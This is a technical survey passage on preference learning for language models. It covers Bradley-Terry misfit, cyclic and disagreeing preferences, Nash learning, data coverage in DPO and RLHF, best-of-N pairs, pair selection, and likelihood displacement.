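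*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, a 2025 paper, uses a weaker test, which requires only that the reward function give the higher score to whichever response most people prefer. The paper proves that such a function exists exactly when the preferences contain no cycles. The 90% example passes this test but fails the Bradley-Terry one. When the three pairs are equally frequent, the best-fitting rewards for neighbouring responses are 1.63 apart. These rewards predict 84% for the two neighbouring pairs and 96% for C against A, so they get the order right but the percentages wrong. In the cycle example, every reward function gets at least one pair wrong.

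### How large the misfit is

Wills and colleagues measure the violation with a quantity they call triangle-curl. Draw three responses to a prompt independently, from the same distribution that supplies the comparisons, and add up the log-odds around the triangle. Triangle-curl is the average square of this sum:

$$\mathcal{I}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\ell(y_1,y_2)+\ell(y_2,y_3)+\ell(y_3,y_1)\big)^2\Big].$$

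𝓘 is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Otherwise it bounds the excess loss, which is the lowest loss a reward function can reach minus the loss of a predictor that knows every choice probability. If the reward function can take any form, the excess loss is at most 𝓘/24, because the part of the log-odds that no reward function can match has a mean square of 𝓘/3, and an error in the log-odds adds at most an eighth of its square to the logistic loss.

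The excess loss is also at least δ²𝓘/6 if all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The condition is needed because near 0 and 1 a big change in log-odds barely changes the probability. In the 70% cycle, with the three responses equally common and counting only comparisons between different responses, the bounds are 0.032 and 0.090, and the excess loss is 0.082. In the 90% example, the excess loss is 0.024, well under the upper bound of 0.067.

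A larger model can't reduce this error, because any network that gives each response one score produces score differences that sum to zero around every triangle. The same applies to DPO, whose implicit reward is also one score per response. For a common type of network, Wills and colleagues prove a bound with two terms. The first shrinks as the network gets deeper and wider, while the second, 𝓘/24, doesn't depend on the network's size. The first term may shrink very slowly. If the input has 1,000 dimensions, doubling the width lowers it by at most about 0.3%.

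More data doesn't solve the problem either. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) tests reward learning on two sets of synthetic preferences that have the same best-fitting reward, though only one set follows the Bradley-Terry model. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned reward approached the best fit in both cases. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the Bradley-Terry preferences, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the other set.

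### A fit that depends on which questions people answer

In the 70% cycle, the best-fitting rewards depend on how often labellers see each pair. With β = 1 and the usual reference policy, the results are:

| Pair shown eight times as often as each other pair | Rewards of A, B and C | Optimal policy for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal frequencies) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| A and B | 0.34, −0.34, 0 | 0.63, 0.19, 0.18 |
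| B and C | 0, 0.34, −0.34 | 0.47, 0.40, 0.13 |
| C and A | −0.34, 0, 0.34 | 0.38, 0.32, 0.30 |

When the frequencies are equal, the three responses tie, so DPO returns the reference policy unchanged. In the second row, the fit ranks A first, then C, then B. It predicts that A beats C and C beats B, but people prefer C to A and B to C.

This happens because the Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each response's overall share of wins. When labellers mostly compare A with B, A wins 66% of its comparisons and B wins 34%. C wins 70% of the time against A and 30% against B, so it wins 50% overall and ranks between them. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove that when pairs are sampled independently from a policy and the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit exactly, changing that policy can change the fitted reward gaps.

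Each response sometimes beats each of the others, so Ford's condition holds and every row of the table has a unique optimum. Two-stage RLHF and DPO share this optimum, as they do when a true reward exists. Uniqueness here means only that the data and the sampling scheme together determine one optimum.

The tie may not be the most accurate answer. With equal frequencies, it predicts 50% of choices correctly if a tie counts as half. Ranking A above B and B above C would get 57% right, though its loss would be higher. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) describes another way loss and accuracy can diverge, which doesn't require a cycle. If a network can only give two responses nearly equal scores, putting them in the wrong order barely increases the loss.

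### When the data have a Bradley-Terry form

Pukdee and colleagues give a condition on how the pairs arise. Suppose that, for each prompt, the chosen response comes from a distribution p₊ and the rejected response comes independently from another distribution, p₋. The choice probabilities then follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with reward

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}.$$

The odds that C is chosen over A, rather than A over C, are p₊(C)p₋(A) to p₊(A)p₋(C), a ratio that splits into one factor for each response. In the running example, drawing rejected responses from the reference policy and chosen ones from π\* at β = 1 gives C odds of 4 to 1 over A, as before.

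Conversely, if choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, some independent pair of distributions would produce the same choice probabilities, but the actual data need not have come from such a pair. Dependence between the two responses therefore suggests that the model may not fit, but doesn't prove it. Pukdee and colleagues give an example of dependence in which someone writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one. They add that independence is hard to test in data as complex as text.

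Developers can meet the condition by using one model to write all the chosen responses and another to write all the rejected ones, as Olmo 3's developers did. If the two models write independently, a reward function fits the resulting labels perfectly, even though nobody compared the responses. A good fit to the Bradley-Terry model is therefore not evidence that the labels reflect what people want.

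### Labellers who disagree

Cycles can arise even if every labeller is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three labellers, whose rankings from best to worst are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof that such a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. This can't be true when the set of responses is fixed. With three responses, and annotators who each pick one of the six possible rankings at random, the chance of a majority cycle levels off at about 9%. With many responses, at least one cycle is much more likely, but one cycle among thousands of sets of three responses would hardly affect how well a reward function fits the preferences.

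Disagreement among users also causes problems even without cycles. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1. A reward model fitted to everyone's choices then describes a "mythical user" who may not resemble any real user. If labellers compare responses drawn independently from one distribution, the fitted rewards rank responses by their average win rate, which is the Borda count from voting theory.

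A win rate loses information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose users pick the worst possible response over the best only 1% of the time. For 19% of users, response A has a utility of 1 and every other response has a utility of 0. For the other 81%, A has a utility of 0 and every other response has a utility of 0.1. The minority's strong preference for A cancels out the majority's weak preference against it, so every pair splits evenly. A's average utility is 0.19 and every other response's is 0.08, but if each user compares only one pair, no method can identify A.

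Gölz and colleagues call the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method achieves its distortion. For users who make the 1% error above, the limits with unlimited comparisons are:

| Method | No limit on KL divergence | Limited KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage RLHF and DPO | More than 2.34, at most 5.50 | No general bound known for independent pairs; can be infinite for other sampling schemes |
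| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |

Nash learning is the alternative described below. No method can guarantee better than 2.34 if each user answers once and there are many responses.

RLHF and DPO do badly in the right-hand column, and a smaller example shows why. It has three new responses, P, Q and R. For 95% of users, R has a utility of 1, P has 0.22 and Q has 0, while the other 5% like only Q. Suppose R makes up 98% of the responses drawn for comparison. Q beats R 5.9% of the time and P beats R 5.0% of the time, so Q gets the higher reward, even though P beats Q in 70% of direct comparisons. This matters only if the policy can't produce R, as when the reference policy almost never does. The KL limit then leaves a choice between P and Q, and training picks Q. Average utility is 0.05, whereas P would have given 0.21.

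The ratio in examples of this kind grows exponentially as users become more consistent. These examples depend on comparing responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be if the compared responses come from the reference policy.

Dong and colleagues study reward models whose features don't distinguish all the responses. They split the excess loss exactly into a part due to detail missing from the features and a part due to disagreement that no reward can fit. In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each is preferred to the next with probability 2/3. The loss comes from missing detail if the features merge two of the responses, and from disagreement if they separate all three, which reveals the cycle. The same split applies to DPO. They conclude that richer features can make the overall fit worse.

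That conclusion doesn't follow. In their example, the lowest possible excess loss is 0.057 with either set of features. If richer features keep every distinction the poorer ones made, they can express all the same rewards, so the lowest attainable loss can't rise. Dong and colleagues did find that the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, both on synthetic data and on people's ratings of jokes and sushi. When features are nested in this way, the rise beyond that number must come from something other than an exact best fit, such as incomplete optimisation or a restriction on the rewards.

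### A policy that no other policy beats

Without a true reward, training needs a different target from π\*. Munos and colleagues propose a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. The target solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the player whose response is preferred wins. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery. In the 70% cycle, it gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, so every opposing policy wins exactly half the time. A policy that always answered A would lose 70% of the time to one that always answered C.

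Finding this policy requires a preference model that takes two responses together as input and predicts which one people prefer. Such a model can represent a cycle. In the ideal case, it also learns each pair's probability separately, so the frequencies that changed the table above have no effect.

The equilibrium isn't always unique. If people were indifferent between A, B and C, every policy would qualify. Munos and colleagues restore uniqueness by charging both players for departing from the reference policy, at a rate τ:

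$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

For any positive τ there is exactly one equilibrium. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the penalties make the payoff strictly concave in one player's policy and strictly convex in the other's. At the equilibrium,

$$\pi(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y\succ\pi)/\tau\big).$$

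This resembles the closed form for π\*, with a win rate in place of the reward. The win rate depends on the policy itself, so we have to solve the formula for the policy. For the 70% cycle, the solution gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.51, 0.28 and 0.21 at τ = 1, and 0.45, 0.24 and 0.31 at τ = 0.1.

The penalty weakens the guarantee, because a policy that always answers C beats the τ = 0.1 equilibrium 54% of the time. The equilibrium is unbeaten only when the comparison includes the penalties. It also differs from π\* when a true reward exists. With the original rewards of 0, ln 2 and ln 4, the equilibrium at τ = 1 is (0.44, 0.31, 0.24), whereas π\* at β = 1 is (0.26, 0.32, 0.42). Unlike rewards, win rates can't differ by more than 1, so the same penalty keeps the equilibrium closer to the reference.

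Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also reflects a divided population better. If A's win rate over B in the cycle rises from 70% to 71%, then without a KL penalty, the policy that maximises the fitted reward always answers A. The equilibrium barely moves, giving C 34% and the other two 33% each. But a KL penalty smooths the reward-based policy too, so the argument matters mainly when the penalty is small.

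### What the alternative costs

For ten responses, a general preference model must learn 45 pairwise preferences, whereas a reward model must learn only nine independent reward differences. A general preference model also can't infer the preference between A and C from those between A and B and between B and C, so it must estimate it from similar pairs. The equilibrium is unique for a given preference model, but the data may be consistent with many preference models. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) cites the poor accuracy of these models away from their training data as a main reason for keeping the KL penalty.

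Solving the game also takes a lot of computation, because each training step has to generate two responses and compare them using the preference model. In many standard methods, the current policy can circle around the equilibrium, and only the average of all past policies converges. Storing many copies of a language model is impractical, so Munos and colleagues developed Nash-MD, in which the current policy plays against a blend of itself and the reference policy. This makes the current policy converge without averaging. After T exact updates, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). At τ = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 would take about 80,000 updates.

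Another option is to label single responses as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) does this and trains the policy towards the distribution of good responses. Given enough data, and without the KL term that Higuchi and Suzuki add in practice, the policy converges to that distribution. The method needs no model of how people compare responses, but it assumes that the reference policy mixes good and bad responses in the same proportion for every prompt, so that hard questions get good answers as often as easy ones. This assumption also limits how much the policy can improve. For example, if half the reference policy's responses are good, training can at most double the probability of any response.

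### Is Bradley-Terry close enough?

The best defence of the Bradley-Terry model is that a small violation does little harm. If C beats A 75% of the time in the running example instead of 80%, the log-odds no longer sum to zero, but the upper bound on the excess loss is about 0.001, compared with a total loss of about 0.6. The pair frequencies also lose most of their influence, because the fitted odds of C over A stay between 3 to 1 and 4 to 1 however often labellers see each pair. With equal frequencies, the policy is (0.29, 0.32, 0.39), which is close to π\*.

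Experiments give the defence some support. Munos and colleagues trained summarisers with two-stage RLHF and with several versions of Nash learning, and had the language model PaLM 2 Large judge pairs of summaries. The RLHF model beat the starting model 99% of the time. Among six settings of Nash-MD, the best beat RLHF 60% of the time, two more won 56% and 52%, one tied, and the other two lost. The 60% figure is biased upward because it is the best of six. Munos and colleagues also warn that the comparison isn't fair, since the reward model and the preference model may differ in quality. Still, dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption brought no large gain on this task.

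High benchmark accuracy can overstate how well a reward function fits the preferences. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on four preference datasets and tested them on prompts from UltraFeedback, where they predicted between 74% and 82% of the labels correctly. But another reward model had supplied the test labels, so the test could not include cyclic preferences, which no reward function can fit.

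Dong and colleagues cite another reassuring result, by Xiao and colleagues (2025). If every pair of responses gets a label from a single person, RLHF gives the highest reward to any response that wins all its comparisons, because such a response has the most wins. The result doesn't apply when the labels form a cycle and no response wins all its comparisons.

Measuring triangle-curl in real preference data would settle the matter, but Wills and colleagues leave constructing an estimator to future work. Estimating triangle-curl directly requires at least three responses to the same prompt, with several labels on each of the three pairs. A dataset with one labelled pair per prompt contains no triangles. Whatever the choice probabilities in such a dataset, some reward function can fit them exactly, so the labels can't be used to test whether the Bradley-Terry model would hold for a third response.

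## Which comparisons determine the policy

Rafailov and colleagues argue that reward modelling and direct preference optimisation share an optimum, but they assume that the dataset contains enough pairwise comparisons. No language-model dataset comes close to meeting Ford's condition, so researchers use graded measures instead.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage is how fully the compared responses include those that a policy might produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, take their definition from reinforcement learning. Suppose labellers compare responses drawn from the reference policy. It covers a policy π with constant C if

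$$\max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C.$$

Global coverage requires one constant C that works for every policy. The hardest policy to cover always gives the response that the reference policy is least likely to produce, so C must be at least 1 divided by that response's probability. In the running example, this bound is 1/0.2 = 5. If the reference policy is a language model that assigns a probability of one half to each token of some 100-token response, the bound is at least 10³⁰. Local coverage requires a constant that works only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference policy.

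Song and colleagues prove that a policy's shortfall on the KL-regularised objective is at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference policy. C is the global constant for DPO. For two-stage RLHF, it is the local constant with a KL limit of 2R/β, provided the reward model's outputs always lie between −R and R.

They also show by counterexample that DPO needs global coverage. Suppose the reference policy produces two responses and never a third, and DPO's implicit rewards for the first two are each 0.1 too low. The difference between the two rewards is still correct, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. With β = 1, each of the two responses has about 90% of its probability under π\*, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third. Because the reference policy never produces the third response, the KL divergence is infinite and the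 objective is minus infinity.

Unlike the counterexample by Xu and colleagues, this one doesn't need one-sided labels, but it shares the weakness of depending on a reference probability of exactly zero. If the third response had a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰, the KL penalty would be large but finite, at about 6.

Song and colleagues concede that two-stage RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. The separation therefore comes from the bound on the reward, which developers often enforce by clipping or normalising it. The closed form implies that no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(2R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 5 × 10⁸, so a response that starts at 10⁻³⁰ stays negligible. With R = 5, the factor is about 10⁴³, so the bound no longer guarantees that the response stays negligible.

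This simple limit is stronger than local coverage as the theorem defines it. A policy can give a probability of 0.3 to the response that has probability 10⁻³⁰ under the reference policy, and still have a KL divergence of only about 20, the limit for R = 1 and β = 0.1. If every policy within that KL limit is included, the local constant is about 3 × 10²⁹, hardly better than the global one.

### Adding fresh samples to DPO

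Song and colleagues propose a hybrid method, HyPO, which adds λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy to the DPO loss on the labelled pairs. Estimating that divergence requires new responses from the policy being trained, but they don't need labels.

When labellers compare only A and B, their labels don't determine the probability of C, but HyPO's penalty makes the optimum unique. As λ shrinks towards zero, this optimum approaches the DPO minimiser closest to the reference policy. That minimiser gives C a probability of 0.21, roughly the same as under the reference policy, compared with 0.42 under π\*.

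On a summarisation task, HyPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut its KL divergence from 69 to 49. A 1.4-billion-parameter model improved by about four points. PPO still had higher win rates in comparable experiments, so controlling the drift explains only part of reinforcement learning's advantage.

### Coverage through shared features

A network's shared weights can determine a reward that the labels leave open. Suppose the policy's log-weights are linear in one feature, on which B lies halfway between A and C. If labels on A and B fix B's reward at ln 2 above A's, the model has to put C's reward another ln 2 higher, at ln 4 above A's. That value happens to be correct, so labels on one pair are enough to determine π\*.

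They would determine the same policy if C were dangerous and its true reward were −5. Nothing in the labels could reveal the mistake.

Song and colleagues give a similar three-response example, but the reward they print makes the unseen response the worst of the three, so the reward's two weights need swapping. Their simulation, which is more convincing, used 100 responses with 16 features each and labelled only half of them. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, although it was unlabelled. When each response had a separate score instead, DPO raised the average probability of unlabelled responses regardless of their quality.

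Han and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. For each compared pair, take the gradient g of the difference in implicit reward with respect to the policy's weights. The comparisons cover the model if the matrix

$$\Sigma_D = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[g\,g^{\top}\big]$$

is positive in every direction that could change a preference between any two candidate responses. It is zero along any change to the weights that the labels cannot detect.

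### Why online training beat offline training

Online training often beats offline training even when both rely on the same human labels. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested five explanations for this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*.

The online and offline runs both used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that pushes the log-ratio gap towards a fixed target instead of fitting a logistic curve. They differed in where the pairs came from. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for the human labellers. Its labels trained the offline policy directly, as well as a smaller preference model that evaluated the online policy's responses. On all four tasks, online training reached a higher peak win rate and did better at the same KL divergence.

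Online training covers a wider range of responses as the policy changes. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained an offline policy on them in shuffled order. Using the original order would have reproduced the online run exactly. With shuffling, the policy was little better than one trained on ordinary offline data on most tasks, though it came close to the online result on chatbot conversations. A small amount of shuffling did not make the policy worse.

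**Poor responses in the offline data.** When both responses in each pair were replaced with samples from a strong, fully trained online policy, the offline policy improved only slightly on its starting point.

The separate preference model predicted the labels better than the offline policies, whose accuracy peaked at about 70%. But more accurate offline policies did not produce better responses. Online policies produced the best responses, even though they classified the original pairs at or below chance.

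Online training kept its lead on most tasks when the contrastive loss was replaced with one that used only the winning response of each pair. This time, however, shuffled online data did about as well as online training, so coverage may explain the gap for this loss.

**Small policies.** Increasing the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The shuffling test is the most informative about whether the optimum is unique. If the policy could take any form and training always reached the minimum of the loss, the order of the pairs would not affect the result. The order had a large effect, so the offline runs did not stop at a minimum determined by the data alone. A dataset can therefore satisfy every coverage condition and still produce a poor policy in a few thousand training steps.

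Tang and colleagues found that drawing at least one response in each pair from the starting model helped offline training. Such pairs resemble those at the start of an online run.

Later papers also find that fresh samples help, but they differ on why. Swamy and colleagues ruled out several of the same explanations and concluded that the gap arises because judging responses is easier than writing them. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the best of several samples from the current model, as scored by a reward model, and repeated the step once. The final policy beat ordinary DPO 58.6% of the time. It also had guidance from a strong reward model and an extra round of training, so the result does not isolate the effect of fresh samples.

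### Chosen and rejected responses

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) find in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that a small amount of on-policy data, meaning pairs that include responses from the model being trained, is enough to improve results. Making 10% of the training pairs on-policy raised an 8-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.5% to 39.4%. Using 20% brought no further gain. When the chosen responses were of lower quality, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

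Their main claim is that the quality of the chosen response matters far more than that of the rejected one. They sorted the responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into five levels of quality and trained on different combinations:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
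| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Tang and colleagues used much smaller models and changed both responses at once, moving both away from what the starting model would write. These differences may explain why the result above seems to conflict with the finding that pairs from a strong policy barely helped.

The theoretical explanation that Pan and colleagues offer is weaker than their data. When chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions p₊ and p₋, the DPO loss has its minimum at

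$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With β = 1 and rejected responses from the reference policy, training produces p₊ itself, so they conclude that the chosen responses limit how good the policy can become. That conclusion no longer follows at smaller β. If the chosen responses in the running example come from π\* at β = 1, 42% of them are C, but training with β = 0.1 would give C a probability of 99.9%.

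The formula also gives p₋ as much influence as p₊. If β = 1, drawing the rejected responses equally often from A, B and C, instead of from the reference policy, lowers C's probability from 0.42 to 0.27. In the experiments, this influence was small for one model and one way of grading responses, but theory gives no reason to expect it to be small in general.

Pan and colleagues also study online training in which the chosen responses stay fixed and only the rejected ones come from the current policy. For small β, they show that its gradient is close to that of ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a KL penalty. The two methods performed similarly in their two tests, with win rates of 37.6% and 35.8% on UltraFeedback and 19.0% and 18.7% on a second dataset. Generating new responses therefore does not guarantee new information about preferences; a person or a model has to judge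 the responses.

### Best-of-N pairs

Developers often make preference pairs by generating N responses to a prompt and labelling the best one "chosen". They label either the worst response or a random one of the others "rejected". In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study what reward a model learns from such pairs.

They start with a simpler case, in which the rejected response is a separate draw from the same model. Let F(y) be the probability that a random response is no better than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it is strictly worse. The best of N responses is y with probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N, because all N must be no better than y and not all of them may be worse. The best-fitting reward is then

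$$r(y) = \log\frac{F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N}{P_{\mathrm{base}}(y)},$$

up to a constant, where P_base is the distribution that the responses come from. This reward puts all responses in the right order, but it ignores how much better one is than another. It depends only on their order, on N and on P_base.

In the running example, with the reference policy as P_base and β = 1, the pairs give:

| N | Reward of B minus A | Reward of C minus B | Policy for A, B and C | Share of pairs that compare A with B |
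|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.25, 0.39, 0.36 | 39% |
| 4 | 2.23 | 0.94 | 0.06, 0.35, 0.59 | 26% |
| 8 | 4.25 | 2.03 | 0.004, 0.16, 0.83 | 11% |
| 16 | 8.03 | 3.95 | 0.00002, 0.03, 0.97 | 2% |

Both true gaps are 0.69, and no row matches them. Each row has a unique optimum that differs from π\*. Choosing N has much the same effect as choosing β.

The pairs that developers actually use have no finite optimum, because the rejected response comes from the same N candidates as the chosen one and is always worse. The labels are one-sided for both best-against-worst and best-against-random pairs, however many pairs there are. In the simpler case, where the rejected response is drawn separately, the gaps are finite only because that response is sometimes better than the best of the N, so the label is wrong. A human who sometimes picks the wrong response would also keep the gaps finite.

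If the rewards have a fixed bound, a finite best fit exists. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this fit approaches the one for the corresponding independent pairs as N grows. The error is of order 1/(N − 1) when the rejected response is picked at random, and exponentially small when it is the worst response.

A larger N has two opposing effects on learning from limited data. It widens the reward gaps, or margins, roughly in proportion to N, so a given estimation error is less likely to reverse an order. But it also makes the comparisons less varied, as the last column shows. Pukdee and colleagues measure this variety by connectivity, which is based on the mean squared difference between two reward functions' gaps. Connectivity is the smallest possible ratio of this difference on the training pairs to its value on the pairs of interest. If all three pairs in the example are of equal interest,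 connectivity falls from 0.89 at N = 2 to 0.48 at N = 16.

Best-against-worst pairs lose variety faster. At N = 8, 83% of them compare C with A and only 0.4% compare C with B, although the choice between the two better responses may matter most. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the middle responses by training on a graph of all the ranked candidates, with no arrows between tied responses. Every arrow still points from better to worse, so the loss needs a separate KL penalty to have a finite minimum.

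Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. On synthetic data, N = 2 overtook N = 8 as the number of labels grew, and was up to ten points more accurate with 131,072 labels. On UltraFeedback prompts, a larger N helped when there were few labels, and a smaller N caught up but never overtook it. All of these tests measured how well a reward model ranks responses, and none involved training a policy.

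### Choosing pairs to label

Generating responses is cheap compared with paying people to judge them. Han and colleagues therefore propose generating many responses and labelling only the most useful pairs. Their upper and lower bounds on the shortfall from π\* both depend on the choice of pairs through one number,

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\big(I(\theta^*)\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}(\theta^*)\big),$$

divided by the number of labels. Here θ\* is the weights of π\*, Σ_D† is the pseudoinverse of the coverage matrix, and I measures how sensitive the policy is to each change in the weights. A good set of pairs gives precise estimates in the directions to which the policy is most sensitive.

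When each response has its own score, this number is a weighted sum of the variances of the estimated reward gaps between every two responses, treating all labels as equally noisy. Each variance is weighted by the product of the two responses' probabilities under π\*. In the running example, the sum is 0.65 if labellers see the three pairs equally often and 0.72 if the pairs are drawn from the reference policy, so the second method would need about 10% more labels for the same bound. If labellers see only A and B, the bound no longer applies.

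Nobody knows θ\* before training, so Han and colleagues calculate the best pairs at the reference policy's weights instead. They prove that this is nearly optimal if π\* is close enough to the reference. In simulations with a very uneven reference policy, the method did almost as well as using the true θ\*. Drawing pairs in proportion to the reference probabilities did badly and hardly improved with more labels, because the same few responses kept coming up.

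The gains were smaller with real language models. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 50% or 60% of a pool of 160,800 pairs of assistant responses. Training on the pairs their method selected led to higher win rates than training on an arbitrary selection of the same size, at all three sampling temperatures they report.

### Bringing DPO's gradient closer to the objective

Choosing the right pairs can also change the direction of training. For a pair of responses, let Δ\* be the true reward gap and Δ̂ the implicit one. The DPO gradient weights the pair by σ(Δ\*) − σ(Δ̂), an error in predicted probability. The gradient of the KL-regularised objective weights it by Δ\* − Δ̂, an error in reward. When the two gaps are close,

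$$\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\hat\Delta) \approx \sigma'(\hat\Delta)\,(\Delta^*-\hat\Delta), \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma'(\hat\Delta)} = 2 + e^{\hat\Delta} + e^{-\hat\Delta}.$$

Sampling each pair more often by the factor on the right cancels the slope σ′ and makes the two gradients nearly parallel.

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical way to do this. For each pair, it chooses with equal probability between two sampling methods. The first, which corresponds to the 2 in the formula, draws both responses from the current policy π. The second, which corresponds to the exponentials, draws one response from a policy proportional to π e^(r̂), which exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the other from a policy proportional to π e^(−r̂), which partly undoes those changes. PILAF generates the second kind of pair token by token, by mixing the outputs of the current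 and reference models, and this makes sampling take about 1.5 times as much compute.

In the PILAF experiments, a reward model labelled pairs of responses from an 8-billion-parameter model. After a second round of data collection, the policy trained with PILAF had a KL divergence of 25 from the reference policy, compared with 35 for ordinary sampling, and a slightly higher reward. PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training. The reward model's labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the theory's assumption about preferences held by design.

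The approximation fails in several situations:

- **At the start of training.** All implicit rewards are zero, so PILAF is the same as ordinary sampling. If the true reward gap is ln 4, DPO's weight is 0.30 and the linear approximation gives 0.35. If the gap is 5, they are 0.49 and 1.25, so DPO takes far too little notice of large differences.
- **With a limited policy.** Online DPO with PILAF can stay at a poor policy, as Shi and colleagues found. The policy that can adjust only B shows a milder failure. With rewards five times as large, PILAF leaves DPO's adjustment at 0.85, well short of the 1.49 under exact RLHF, because the implicit gap between B and either other response is the same, so the new sampling frequencies leave their relative weights unchanged.
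- **With the coin flip.** The exact method adjusts the odds of the two kinds of pair for each prompt. Feng and colleagues justify even odds by assuming that implicit rewards stay near zero, which stops being true as training succeeds. The error can be small: at π\* in the running example, the exact probability of an exaggerated and weakened pair is 0.58.

Feng and colleagues also show that a label is most informative when the two responses have similar rewards but affect the weights very differently. These near-ties help to measure a fixed reward precisely, so they are the better choice for someone who wants π\*, which depends on the sizes of the reward gaps. The advice to widen margins with a larger N has a different aim, since best-of-N selection changes the reward learned from the data and makes its ranking of responses easier to learn.

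### A checklist for a preference dataset

Practitioners can look for evidence of some conditions for a unique and correct optimum, but other conditions concern uncompared responses or an unobservable reward.

| Question | What a practitioner can check | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Do the labels link the responses? | Draw the comparison graph for each prompt and look for separate groups | The network's shared weights give the right reward to responses outside the graph |
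| Is the best fit finite? | Collect repeat labels and see whether the weaker response ever wins | Early stopping or a penalty sets sensible gaps where it never does |
| Do the labels measure the size of reward gaps? | Find out whether best-of-N selection, or the choice of model, decided the winner | Labellers' error rates reflect how much better one response is |
| Do the pairs resemble what the policy writes? | Calculate the responses' probabilities under the starting model, and sample the policy again during training | Good responses that neither the data nor the samples contain are not important |
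| Has the policy drifted? | Estimate its KL divergence from the reference on fresh, unlabelled responses | A small divergence means that the policy is good as well as close |
| Do the labels constrain the weights? | Calculate the coverage matrix for a small set of trainable weights | The result also holds for the full network and at the weights of π\* |
| Does a reward function fit the preferences? | Label all three pairs among three responses several times each | Other prompts and responses behave in the same way |
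| Can the model represent π\*? | Compare larger and smaller models on held-out labels | The largest model's remaining error comes from noise in the labels |

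## Why chosen responses lose probability, and losses that prevent it

When several policies fit the comparisons equally well, DPO often ends at one that gives the chosen responses less probability than they had at the start of training. The loss still falls because the probability of the rejected responses drops even more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

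### How both responses can lose probability

Each DPO training step moves the weights against this gradient:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The factor σ(·) is the probability of the opposite choice under the implicit rewards, so a pair has less effect as the policy fits it better. The second factor favours the chosen response over the rejected one, but has no term that holds either response's probability at a particular level.

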